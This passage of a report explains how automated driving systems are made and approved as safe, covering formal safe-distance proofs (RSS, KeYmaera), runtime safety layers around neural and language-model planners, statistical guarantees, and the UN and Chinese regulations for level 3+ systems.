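- The gap shrinks to d, and the rear car begins the prescribed response. By definition, d is enough for this response even if the front car brakes at b_max, so the cars do not touch. The danger ends either when the gap is large enough again or when the rear car has stopped and later sets off with a safe gap. Both are safe moments, and the argument starts again from there.

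The rear car never causes a rear-end collision, however long the drive lasts. When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates its response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit on acceleration. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up, so the car never has to brake for one vehicle and accelerate for another.

A proof can still contain an oversight. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car has the better brakes, the formula may accept a gap at which it would hit the front car before stopping. Consider a car at 30 m/s behind a lorry at 20 m/s. The lorry can brake at no more than 3 m/s², while the car is sure to brake at 8 m/s² or more. With ρ and a as before, the formula gives a gap of about 9 metres, but the car needs about 21.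 The original proof assumes that the front vehicle can brake harder than the rear one is sure to. Koopman and his co-authors added a second formula for the other case. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, supported their work as part of a project meant to improve RSS.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the RSS driving rules in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It gives a machine-checked proof that cars following these rules along a lane do not collide. It also derives monitors from the formal model to detect where a simulated car deviates from that model.

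### Verified cruise control

The same distance had already appeared in a proof about cruise control. In 2011, Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, modelled two cars on a straight lane. Differential equations describe how the cars move, and the rear car's controller chooses a new acceleration at least once every ρ seconds. It may always brake. It may choose freely, up to the maximum acceleration, only if the gap is larger than

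v_r²/(2b_min) + (a/b_min + 1)(½aρ² + ρv_r) − v_f²/(2b_max)

The symbols here are those of RSS. Multiplying out the brackets gives exactly the RSS distance, which Mobileye's researchers published six years later.

Loos and her co-authors proved with KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that the two cars never collide. They then extended the result in stages to any number of cars in a lane, to cars that join and leave the lane, and finally to a highway with any number of lanes. Merging made the extension harder because two cars might merge at the same time, one in front of a third car and one behind it. The third car would then have to slow down for the one in front and speed up for the one behind. The proof avoids this conflict by letting a car enter a lane only where it already has a safe gap ahead and behind.

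The proof is practical to maintain because, if engineers change the cruise controller, they have to redo only the part for two cars. The result for the whole highway then follows as before.

The theorem covers every acceleration the controller could choose within the permitted range, so it also applies to a neural network, provided that something keeps the network within that range. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) continues this work for cars under neural control. The 2011 model greatly simplifies real driving by assuming straight lanes, accurate sensors and cars that reach any chosen acceleration instantly. Loos and colleagues left curved lanes and sensor errors for later work.

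### Planner, checker and fallback

Engineers can use such a theorem with an unproved planner only if the system's architecture makes the planner's mistakes harmless. The usual architecture is Simplex, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as a high-performance controller paired with a verified one that takes over when safety is at risk.

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, apply the idea to complete paths. Their safety layer sits between the planner and the controls, and several times a second the car goes through these steps:

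1. Perception reports the surrounding road users, with error margins for their positions and speeds.
2. The planner proposes a path. It may be a neural network, and the safety layer does not trust it.
3. The safety layer calculates every place that each road user could legally reach during the next few seconds. This area is the road user's reachable set.
4. The safety layer keeps the first part of the proposed path and adds a fallback manoeuvre, which takes the car to a safe state such as a standstill on the shoulder.
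5. The checker compares the space the car might occupy on this combined path, allowing for imperfect steering, with all the reachable sets. If they do not overlap, the car may drive the first part, and it stores the fallback in memory.
6. If the check fails or no fallback exists, the car carries out the fallback it stored in the previous cycle.

The last step makes this an induction too. The checker approved the stored manoeuvre as safe for every legal action by other road users, so it remains safe whichever of those actions they took. The car starts a path only if it already has a safe way to end it. If the safety layer's computer fails, the car can still follow the stored manoeuvre.

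Not every system with a fallback has this property. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that accepts a proposed path only if it passes a check, and brakes if no path passes. Its developers acknowledge that this braking does not carry the same assurance as an accepted path. Braking is a reasonable last resort, but it can be dangerous, for instance on a level crossing or just in front of a lorry, so it needs its own check before the car depends on it.

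*SanDRA* (2025) keeps the stricter arrangement for a large language model, a planner that is even harder to analyse. The model proposes driving decisions, and reachability analysis checks them against the possible movements of other vehicles. Meanwhile, the system calculates fallbacks that end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.

### Results on the road and in recorded traffic

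The Munich group's main result is *legal safety*, meaning the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car executed only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored other road users. According to the Technical University of Munich's own account, *The accident preventers* (2020), the software looks three to six seconds ahead, and the simulations showed no loss of driving performance.

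In a related study, *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. One experiment used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved without reacting to a foam car in the BMW's lane. The BMW accelerated to about 36 km/h before the safety layer took over and stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In other experiments, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated car that had cut in, and into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian dummy.

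These experiments show that the monitor can keep the car safe when the planner is bad, but they don't measure how often it would interrupt a good planner. To estimate this, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and used the monitor to check the driver's inputs afterwards. They reported the results from the drive with the most interventions.

| Result of the check | Number | Share |
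|---|---|---|
| Safe fallback found | 6,056 | 98.36% |
| Intervention, justified | 47 | 0.76% |
| Intervention, unnecessary | 54 | 0.88% |
| Total | 6,157 | 100% |

More than half of the justified interventions occurred because the driver was too close to the vehicle in front. Most of the unnecessary interventions occurred because the software did not yet account for right-of-way rules, so it predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the BMW's path. In 14 cases, the program that calculates fallbacks failed to find one.

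A drive took about 23 minutes, so the 54 unnecessary interventions add up to roughly 12 seconds if the checks were evenly spaced. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. This is encouraging for a first version, but one drive on one route is little evidence of how it would perform in other cities. The interventions were also hypothetical, so the drive didn't test how drivers behind the BMW would react to them.

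### What the proof covers

The guarantee has the form of a conditional. Whatever path the planner proposes, the car does not cause a collision, provided that:

- perception reports every relevant object, with errors no larger than the stated margins
- other road users stay within the assumed limits, such as b_max or the traffic rules
- the car's brakes and steering perform at least as well as the model assumes
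- the drive begins in a safe state
- the monitor's software and hardware correctly carry out the method in the proof

None of these conditions concerns the planner, which is the method's main attraction. Pek and colleagues argue that developers can change the planner at any time without certifying it, because the safety layer checks whatever the planner proposes. Prototypes of the safety layer have only a few thousand lines of ordinary code, which engineers can realistically verify, whereas the planner may have millions of parameters.

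Companies sometimes state the conclusion of a safety proof without its assumptions. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* claims that with RSS a self-driving car "will never cause an accident", whatever makes its driving decisions. The proof covers only cars that satisfy its assumptions. Mobileye expects such cars to be responsible for accidents a thousand times less often than human drivers, a forecast that depends on how often real cars will satisfy those assumptions.

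Even when every condition holds, the theorem covers only collisions. The Waymo cars that drove into a construction closure hit nobody, so a collision monitor could have approved their whole route. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* addresses this gap by also checking whether a command keeps the car out of restricted areas and able to complete its journey. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in monitors for planners based on language models. RSS checks distances and speeds, so it does not detect that the planner has confused left with right or invented part of the scene unless the mistake brings the car too close to something.

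### Missed and imaginary objects

A monitor can protect only road users that have been detected. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor treats the space she occupies as empty and approves a path through it. Pek and Althoff explicitly assume that the sensors detect each obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view. A critic could fairly say that this assumption covers detection, which is harder than the part they proved.

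A monitor can work with less information from perception than a planner needs. It has to detect that something is there and estimate how fast it might move, but not necessarily identify it. Uber's system in Tempe detected the woman early but kept reclassifying her. A monitor that assumed any unidentified object could move at walking pace in any direction would probably have detected in time that she could enter the car's path. But a monitor that uses the perception network's labels can repeat that network's mistakes.

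Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy, with at least two independent sensing systems detecting each object. Their target is one fatality per billion hours. If each system missed a critical object once in 32,000 hours, and the two failed independently, both would miss it about once in a billion hours. Testers could demonstrate the rate for a single system with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, the amount Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider sufficient.

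The calculation holds only if the two sensing systems fail independently. If heavy spray blinds the camera and the laser scanner together in even one in a hundred of these cases, the combined failure rate is over 300 times worse than the target. Two sensing systems are still much better than one, but the billion-hour figure is a statistical claim about sensors and does not come from the proof.

Perception can also report an object that isn't there, such as a pedestrian. The monitor may then order emergency braking, and a driver behind may not stop in time. Under the first rule of RSS, that driver is normally responsible, since everyone must be ready for the car in front to brake. A court may accept that, but someone can still be hurt. Starting the fallback at the latest safe moment, as Pek and Althoff do, at least gives a false detection time to disappear.

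### Icy roads

Friction between the tyres and the road limits b_min, and the car cannot determine that friction exactly before it brakes. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second and a front car that can brake at up to 1.0g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s².

| Weakest braking of the rear car | Safe gap |
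|---|---|
| 0.6g, as on a good dry road | 40.5 m |
| 0.3g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05g, as on ice | 695.3 m |

A car that always allowed for ice would leave a gap of almost 700 metres in front of it even on a dry road, but always assuming a dry road would make it unsafe on ice. The car also needs more distance to stop downhill, because gravity works against the brakes, and in bends, because the tyres need part of their grip for turning.

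Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover dry, flat motorways, and another might cover hills with patches of ice. Engineers prove that a given distance is safe in the worst case within each micro-ODD, and the car selects a micro-ODD based on the temperature, the map, recent rain and the behaviour of its brakes. Near freezing point, the car would switch to a cautious micro-ODD before reaching a bridge, even if it had detected no ice.

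They concede that this may look like moving the uncertainty elsewhere, and to some extent it is, because the proof no longer helps if the car selects the wrong micro-ODD. But the remaining question, how often the car classifies the road as dry when it isn't, is narrower, and testers can measure the answer. The approach also lets a manufacturer start with a car that drives very slowly in most conditions and raise its speed as engineers validate more micro-ODDs.

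### Overcautious driving

A monitor that allowed for every possible event would never let the car drive. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary, and the gap in the 30 m/s example would grow from 79 to 135 metres. Reachable sets also grow quickly. A car that may brake or accelerate by 5 m/s² can be up to 2.5 metres from its expected position after one second and 10 metres after two. In the monitor's calculation, a few such cars can soon block the whole road.

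The Munich method deals with this by proving the safety of only a short stretch at a time. The planner can still work far ahead on the assumption that other road users will behave normally, as long as the car has a fallback for the next few seconds. By the time the car reaches the uncertain part, new measurements have usually ruled out most of the possibilities.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies much the same approach to places the car can't see. Koopman and colleagues note that a car would cause permanent gridlock if it assumed a child behind every parked vehicle. The 2026 paper's planner acts on an optimistic plan only if a fallback would still be safe for every movement the other road users could make. Otherwise, it carries out its existing fallback. The safety argument holds only if the calculated reachable sets, meaning the places other road users could get to,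 are exact or too large. In practice, the developers use traffic rules to limit these sets, so they may not include a child who runs into the road illegally.

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a planner that shrinks the sets by learning from the behaviour of nearby vehicles during the drive, and includes a theorem that a safe plan always remains available. The car can then drive less cautiously behind a steady driver. However, the guarantee depends on what the car has learned, and a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes can still brake hard when a dog runs into the road.

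*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tries to make overrides rarer. The safety layer sends the planner the locations of obstacles it has confirmed, so the planner can choose another path before the monitor has to intervene. The safety layer also uses the network's lane boundaries to determine which obstacles matter. The developers rightly argue that a car needs correct lane boundaries in any case, but the guarantee then depends partly on the output of a trained network, which the architecture was meant to avoid.

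### Drivers who break the assumptions

No parameter values suit every driver. Some owners install better tyres and brakes, so their cars can stop faster than any reasonable b_max. Hitting a boulder on the road can stop a car even faster. Koopman and colleagues also mention vehicles that slide backwards down icy hills, and cars that swerve aside to reveal a stationary vehicle just ahead.

A broken assumption does not always cause a crash, because the formula combines several worst cases. In the 79-metre example, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the rear car was accelerating at the time and can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 34 km/h. If it can brake at 6 m/s², it stops with almost 30 metres to spare. There is still a safety margin, but the proof no longer establishes its size.

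The Munich software first assumes that everyone obeys the rules, then drops that assumption for any road user who breaks one. This helps with a driver who is already speeding, but less with a first violation just in front of the car. Some of the numerical limits are also tight. In the BMW experiments, the software assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s (7.2 km/h). A running child is faster than that, so the guarantee did not cover this case with those settings.

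Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming common sense from other road users, but their own method assumes legal behaviour, at least at first. They disagree about which assumptions are reasonable, and mathematics cannot settle that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because the parameters determine what every driver may assume about the others. IEEE 2846, a standard that grew out of early work at Intel, is a step towards this. According to roboticlab.eu, it provides a framework for a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users can foreseeably behave. It remains difficult to argue that such a set is complete.

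### From research to cars in use

Evidence of proved monitors in ordinary cars is scarce. Koopman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Mobileye was using RSS in its test fleet of fully automated vehicles, and that the model also suits driver assistance. Mobileye still promotes RSS, but its description of the model does not establish that the software in a particular car follows it.

Other monitors are at an earlier stage. *Synergistic Simplex* reports tests in the driving simulator CARLA. The network used there could not accept constraints from outside, so the paper tests the messages from the safety layer to the planner separately, with software built on the nuPlan driving dataset. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a modular path checker intended for automotive hardware, but the fallback was not yet fully integrated and the checker had not been tested in a vehicle.

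The need for proven safeguards around networks is growing as networks take over planning as well as perception. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of systems that train the whole chain from perception to planning together, finds that most published work reports better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees. It expects practical systems to need a monitor that constrains the trained planner.

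## What each method leaves open, and how approval combines them

A correctness proof covers every input in its range, including inputs nobody has imagined, but it establishes only the property that someone wrote down, within the engineers' model of the world. People who examine a function can question both the property and the model, but they see only a sample of its behaviour. Four hypothetical examples show which faults each method would find.

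### A proof that leaves out cyclists

Suppose a safety layer like the one from Munich compares each planned path with every place that cars, lorries and pedestrians could reach, but its specification omits cyclists. The proof is still valid, because no approved path touches a car, a lorry or a pedestrian. The car could hit a cyclist without contradicting the theorem, so neither a faster verifier nor a machine-checked proof would find the fault.

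If the specification's list of road users omits cyclists, a person who compares the list with an ordinary street would probably notice within minutes. Tests would reveal the omission only if they included a cyclist, and testers who derive their scenarios from the specification would leave cyclists out again. That is a good reason to have people who haven't read the specification write some of the scenarios.

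A milder version is harder to spot. Suppose the developers notice the gap and treat cyclists as pedestrians, for whom the Munich software used a top speed of 2 m/s. The safety layer then allows for a cyclist travelling at most six metres in three seconds, but someone riding at 7 m/s covers 21. Because the specification now includes cyclists, a reviewer has to check the top speed to see that it still fails to protect them.

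Engineers could avoid the list by requiring the car to respond to any object at all, but then it would have to brake for a fly. While UN experts were finishing their rules for automated driving, some of them questioned whether a definition would require a car to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that indexes UN vehicle regulations. The experts agreed to discuss it further. Someone has to decide which objects the car must respond to, because that can't be settled by a proof.

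### A million passed tests

Now take a small network that decides whether the car may turn across oncoming traffic. It receives the distance to the nearest oncoming car (0 to 200 metres), that car's speed (0 to 40 m/s) and the width of road to cross (5 to 25 metres). It decides correctly except in one small region, where it wrongly answers "go": a distance of 40 to 40.5 metres, a speed of 20 to 20.2 m/s and a width of 10 to 10.1 metres. The oncoming car is then two seconds away. The region's share of all possible inputs is

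(0.5/200) × (0.2/40) × (0.1/20) = 6.25 × 10⁻⁸

or one in 16 million. A million random tests have a 94% chance of missing it. The testers would conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than three in a million inputs fail, and they would be right. But if a million cars each made 20 such turns a day, and met all combinations equally often, there would be more than one dangerous turn a day.

A proof attempt would catch this fault. The inputs are three physical quantities, so engineers can write down when the car must wait. A verifier that searches the whole input range would then return an input from the bad region. Testers could also have found the fault with about 48 million random tests, which is feasible in a simulator for a function this small. Each additional input can multiply the number of tests needed.

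Testers can also look for gaps in their tests instead of choosing inputs at random. Researchers have proposed measuring how many of a network's units the tests activate, much as software engineers measure how many lines of a program their tests run. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) considers such measures only weakly related to actual defects, because a unit, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning. The ITF warns that manufacturers may tune their systems to a fixed list of scenarios they know in advance, and recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios.

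The proof loses its advantage if the bad region consists of images. A detector might miss people in yellow raincoats in front of yellow walls, and no one has a formula for that set of images. The failure would be found only if an unusually imaginative tester tried that combination or if it caused a crash.

### Steering straight from camera images

An end-to-end model is a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a presentation by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, contrasts it with the traditional chain of sensing, planning and acting. In the chain, perception gives the planner a list of objects, which engineers can compare with the camera image. An end-to-end model does not have to produce such a list.

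An end-to-end driving model could learn to stop for brake lights rather than for whatever is blocking the road, because nearly every obstacle in its training data had a queue of braking cars in front of it. The model would do well in traffic, then drive into a fallen tree on an empty road. If the system had a separate detector, engineers could replay a recording and see that the tree was missing from the detector's list of obstacles, even on a drive where the car stopped. The end-to-end model gives them only a brake command, which looks the same whether the obstacle or the brake lights triggered it.

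A proof about the network would not reveal this fault. Engineers can prove that its steering command never exceeds a limit, most easily by adding a line of code that cuts off larger values. But to prove that the car stops for a tree, they would have to define which images contain one. Only a behavioural test with an obstacle and no other traffic would expose the fault, and someone has to think of that test. A runtime monitor with its own laser scanner could still prevent the collision, but it would not show what the model had learned.

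### Judging whether a driver is attentive

A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and needs a person to take over in others, so it has to assess whether that person is ready. People may disagree about whether a driver is ready. If ten people watch a recording of a driver who keeps glancing at the navigation screen, and seven call the driver attentive, a network's output will differ from the judgment of at least three of them.

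Bensalem and colleagues give this a place in the mathematics. They define a network's error as

error = sum of O(x) over all inputs x for which N(x) ≠ f(x)

where N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the true answer and O(x) is the probability that the input occurs in use. They then split the error into three parts. One arises because training did not find the best parameters, and another because even the best parameters for that network layout fall short of the best possible classifier. The remainder, the Bayes error, is the lowest that any classifier could achieve. It is above zero when different people label the same image differently, and no amount of training reduces it. Clearer instructions for the labellers might.

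The wording of the UN rules has had the same problem. The user must be "suitably engaged" to take back control, and one criterion is where they look. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed in May 2026 specified gaze directed to "the" area relevant to the driving task. Good drivers also look at their mirrors, and in September four countries and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, proposed allowing several such areas, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

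A proof could show that the monitor issues a warning whenever the driver's measured gaze leaves those areas for two seconds, but not that two seconds is the right limit or that a driver who stares at the road is thinking about it. Human validation has to settle the definition. Testers can also replace some of the argument with measurement by recording whether drivers whom the monitor accepts take over in time. The September proposal moves in this direction by also requiring that the user has responded appropriately to the transfer of control.

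### Which guarantee is achievable

Bensalem and colleagues compare three kinds of guarantee for systems with trained components:

- deterministic: there are no failures
- probabilistic: there are no failures, with a certain probability
- statistical: data show, with stated confidence, that the error rate is below a limit

They hold that deterministic guarantees are infeasible in practice because the surroundings are too uncertain, and that practical methods for tight probabilistic guarantees are missing. They consider the statistical kind attainable. It has the form

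P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

For example, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, engineers can be more than 95% confident that the function is wrong in at most one case in a thousand. Conclusions from failure-free miles have the same form.

They don't think such a guarantee is possible for a network alone, because its failures are too easy to find, so they propose running it beside a runtime monitor. The monitor's designers record the features the network computes for known inputs, group similar ones and draw a box around each group. Some boxes represent good decisions and others bad ones. On the road, the monitor accepts a decision if its features fall in a good box and rejects it if they fall in a bad one. Engineers then have to estimate how often decisions within a box are wrong, and how often the features of future inputs will fall in any of the boxes.

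For the errors within a box, they suggest Hoeffding's inequality, among other tools. With m independent samples and confidence 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

If 10,000 samples contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.2% at 95% confidence, whereas the 3/p rule gives 0.03% from the same data. The samples also have to be fresh, because a box drawn around good decisions will contain few bad ones from the data used to draw it. The result applies only while the car meets the same mix of inputs as in the sample. Bensalem and colleagues left combining the two estimates to future work, so they describe a way to reach a guarantee but do not yet provide one.

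In 2023 they argued that verification could not cope with networks of industrial size, and put the limit of methods based on bounds at about 10,000 hidden units. Verifiers have since proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters, so that part of their case is out of date. Faster verifiers do not weaken the argument about the surroundings, which concerns what a car may meet.

It doesn't follow that deterministic proofs have no place in a car. The Munich proof is deterministic but conditional: the car causes no collision if certain assumptions hold. It can therefore cause one only when at least one assumption fails, which gives

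P(causing a collision) ≤ P(assumption 1 fails) + P(assumption 2 fails) + …

Suppose tests indicate that perception misses a relevant object at most once in a million hours, that the brakes are weaker than assumed at most once in two million, and that the monitor malfunctions at most once in ten million. If the proof assumes only that none of these failures occurs, the car causes a collision at most 1.6 times in a million hours. Adding the limits is valid even if the failures tend to coincide, whereas the multiplication that engineers use for redundant sensors requires independent failures. If each limit has 95% confidence, all three hold together with at least 85% confidence.

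When approval combines the methods, the proof reduces the many possible traffic situations to a short list of rates, which tests then estimate. People still have to check whether the list is complete, because a sum based on a model without cyclists won't account for them.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is meant for places that use type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. Such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise each other's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm briefing on the drafts. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a template for a wider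 group that includes the United States, China and Canada. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American vehicle safety agency NHTSA, says each signatory is expected to start incorporating some or all of a GTR into national law, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

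Both sets of rules cover level 3 and above. A manufacturer has to do the following:

1. Run a safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. Auditors examine it.
2. Test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the test environments, including the virtual ones, are credible.
3. Present a safety case, which the authority or an assessor reviews.
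4. Monitor the cars in use, report significant safety events and equip each car to record safety-relevant data.

According to the proposal's record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that wrote the rules said these rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. Approval is therefore mainly direct human validation, in which officials judge an argument and the company behind it. Tests supply much of the evidence.

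The rules have gaps of the kind that reviewers look for in a specification. A British paper from September 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no provision for assessing them, and assessments that match no requirement. If a requirement has no set assessment, two authorities may accept quite different evidence for it.

#### The careful human driver

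The system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. This is a more demanding benchmark than the average driver. But the competent and careful human is hypothetical, so someone has to decide what that driver could do.

A pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops after about 24 metres. A driver who brakes equally hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 35 metres and hits the pedestrian at roughly 29 km/h. Either driver could be considered competent and careful, so whether a system that hits the pedestrian has failed depends on which driver the manufacturer chooses as the standard.

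Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The draft guidance for the UN rules contains no such criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the benchmark as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and no single approach is presumed better. This accommodates different kinds of vehicle, but it also lets a manufacturer choose a careful driver who reacts slowly as the benchmark. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

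#### Whether a proof counts

NHTSA's outline of the draft GTR, the law-firm briefing and the UN's own summary, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News), all describe a framework based on tests, audits and documents. None of them mentions formal proof. Approval does not appear to require a proof, but the framework does not seem to exclude one. In a safety case, a theorem about a safety layer would be evidence for a claim about collisions.

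A proof probably could not replace the tests, though, since manufacturers have to validate the system in all three environments. But it would reduce what they have to show the authority. A manufacturer with 10,000 successful cut-in tests has to persuade the authority that they represent all other cut-ins. If it has proved that its following distance is safe, it has to show only that the braking, sensing and reaction times stay within the limits the proof assumes, and it can direct its track tests at those. An official who cannot read the proof will need an independent expert to assess it.

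#### After approval

Monitoring catches faults missed before release, provided that warning signs appear before injuries. The European Commission has tested some possible signs on a US collection of recorded drives that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on that measure than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time.

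That is useful for noticing a trend across a fleet but not for judging a single drive, because normal drives outnumber crashes so heavily that most alarms would still be false. These signs also measure closeness to other vehicles, so they would not have revealed that Waymo's cars were entering construction closures.

Consumer Reports wants reports to include the miles driven with the system engaged, since crash counts mean little without them. It also fears that the safety case will become a paperwork exercise in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly intervenes later, so it asks for each one to be independently assessed. This seems to be its most important request, because the UN framework depends on someone competent to challenge the manufacturer.

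### China's mandatory standard

China announced its own standard in August 2026. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will be mandatory from 1 July 2027 for cars, buses and lorries with level 3 or level 4 systems, but not for automated parking. Manufacturers must assure safety throughout the product's life and run simulation, field and road tests. Level 3 vehicles must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, so Chinese authorities will also have to decide what readiness means.

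China's national regulation resembles the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that at a UN meeting in January, China's representative described the regulation as based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Binding where a country applies it | Template for national rules | Mandatory |
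| Start | End of January 2027, barring objections | Depends on each country | 1 July 2027 |
| Automation | Level 3 and above | Level 3 and above | Levels 3 and 4 |
| Tests | Simulation, track, road | Simulation, track, road | Simulation, field, road |

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May, when the UN drafts were nearing adoption. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

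### End-to-end systems under these rules

Japan submitted a paper on end-to-end driving to the UN working group on 2 October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' summary lists the benefits as flexible responses to traffic and less need for high-definition maps, which makes deployment cheaper. The concerns are that people have little insight into the model's decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. Japan suggests that the group identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, and only then amend the text, so it does not yet propose any requirements.

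EU approval authorities already face this question with driver assistance. The relevant rule, *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), covers systems that help to control the car. Gouweleeuw and Mostert explain that end-to-end systems may not meet all of its requirements, because engineers sometimes cannot practically hold such a system to specific limits and its behaviour in traditional tests is hard to repeat.

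A line of code can cap any output, but a rigid limit can be wrong on a real road, for instance when it stops the car from steering around an obstacle. Track tests are hard to repeat exactly, even with a frozen network, because the light and the car's position differ slightly from run to run and the network never receives the same images twice.

Article 39 of the EU type-approval regulation allows a manufacturer to apply for an exemption for new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer has to explain the incompatibility and show, with test results, that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that follows the rules. The RDW assesses the company's safety management, the safety concept and the simulation tools, then tests the car on a track and on public roads. The road test includes what its presentation calls a "Driving Behaviour Exam". The approval initially covers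 one member state, and the RDW continues to monitor the cars.

Tesla's supervised driving system shows how much can depend on one such assessment. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objected that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities across the EU on the basis of a single national approval. ETSC expects member states to vote on the system soon, possibly on 15 December (*Q&A*, 2026). The objection has some force, because if every country relies on the same assessors, their mistakes affect every country, much as a software fault affects every car running that software. But 27 separate assessments of the same evidence would not be fully independent, and they would cost much more.

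### Judging outcomes or demanding insight

One argument for judging a driving system by its outcomes is that a pedestrian is equally safe whether the car avoids her with a readable program or an unreadable network. Authorities already license human drivers by watching them drive, without examining how their brains recognise a red light. Rules about behaviour also still apply when the technology changes, whereas a rule requiring a list of detected objects would exclude end-to-end models even if they drove better. Even a correct list does not guarantee safe driving. Uber's car in Tempe hit a woman whom its system had detected more than five seconds before the impact.

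Outcomes are limited as evidence because authorities can observe only some of them before approval. A driving examiner who sees an applicant handle 40 minutes of traffic well can assume a lot about the applicant, including that they will recognise a fallen tree. That inference rests on long experience of human beings, and nobody has comparable experience of a new network. Understanding how the network works is one of the few ways to infer from tested situations how it will behave in untested ones. If engineers know that the model stops for obstacles themselves and not for brake lights, its successes in traffic are evidence that it will also stop for a fallen tree on an empty road.

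Insight also matters after a failure. To keep known risks from returning, the ITF wants AI systems designed so that people can explain how particular inputs led to particular decisions. When Waymo's cars entered construction zones again after a recall, investigators at least had a reason to ask which part of the correction had failed. If nobody can trace an end-to-end model's decisions, the manufacturer may be able to show only that the car now handles the recorded incident.

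Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, makes a broader criticism of the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving. He finds that it evaluates the whole system's behaviour rather than its components' mechanisms, and leaves the remaining uncertainty to road tests and surveillance after sale. He argues that this enrols the public in an endless experiment. Some of this experimentation is unavoidable, since no method before release covers every situation, and new human drivers also learn on public roads. But the criticism is fair where a manufacturer could have resolved the uncertainty earlier and chose not to.

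Requiring insight into a model can also fail. A developer could give an end-to-end model an extra output that lists the objects in view, and this might reassure an authority even if the steering doesn't depend on the list. An authority should therefore ask for explanations it can test. If the manufacturer states that the car braked because of the tree, engineers can remove the tree from the recorded images, leave the brake lights in, and see whether the car still brakes.

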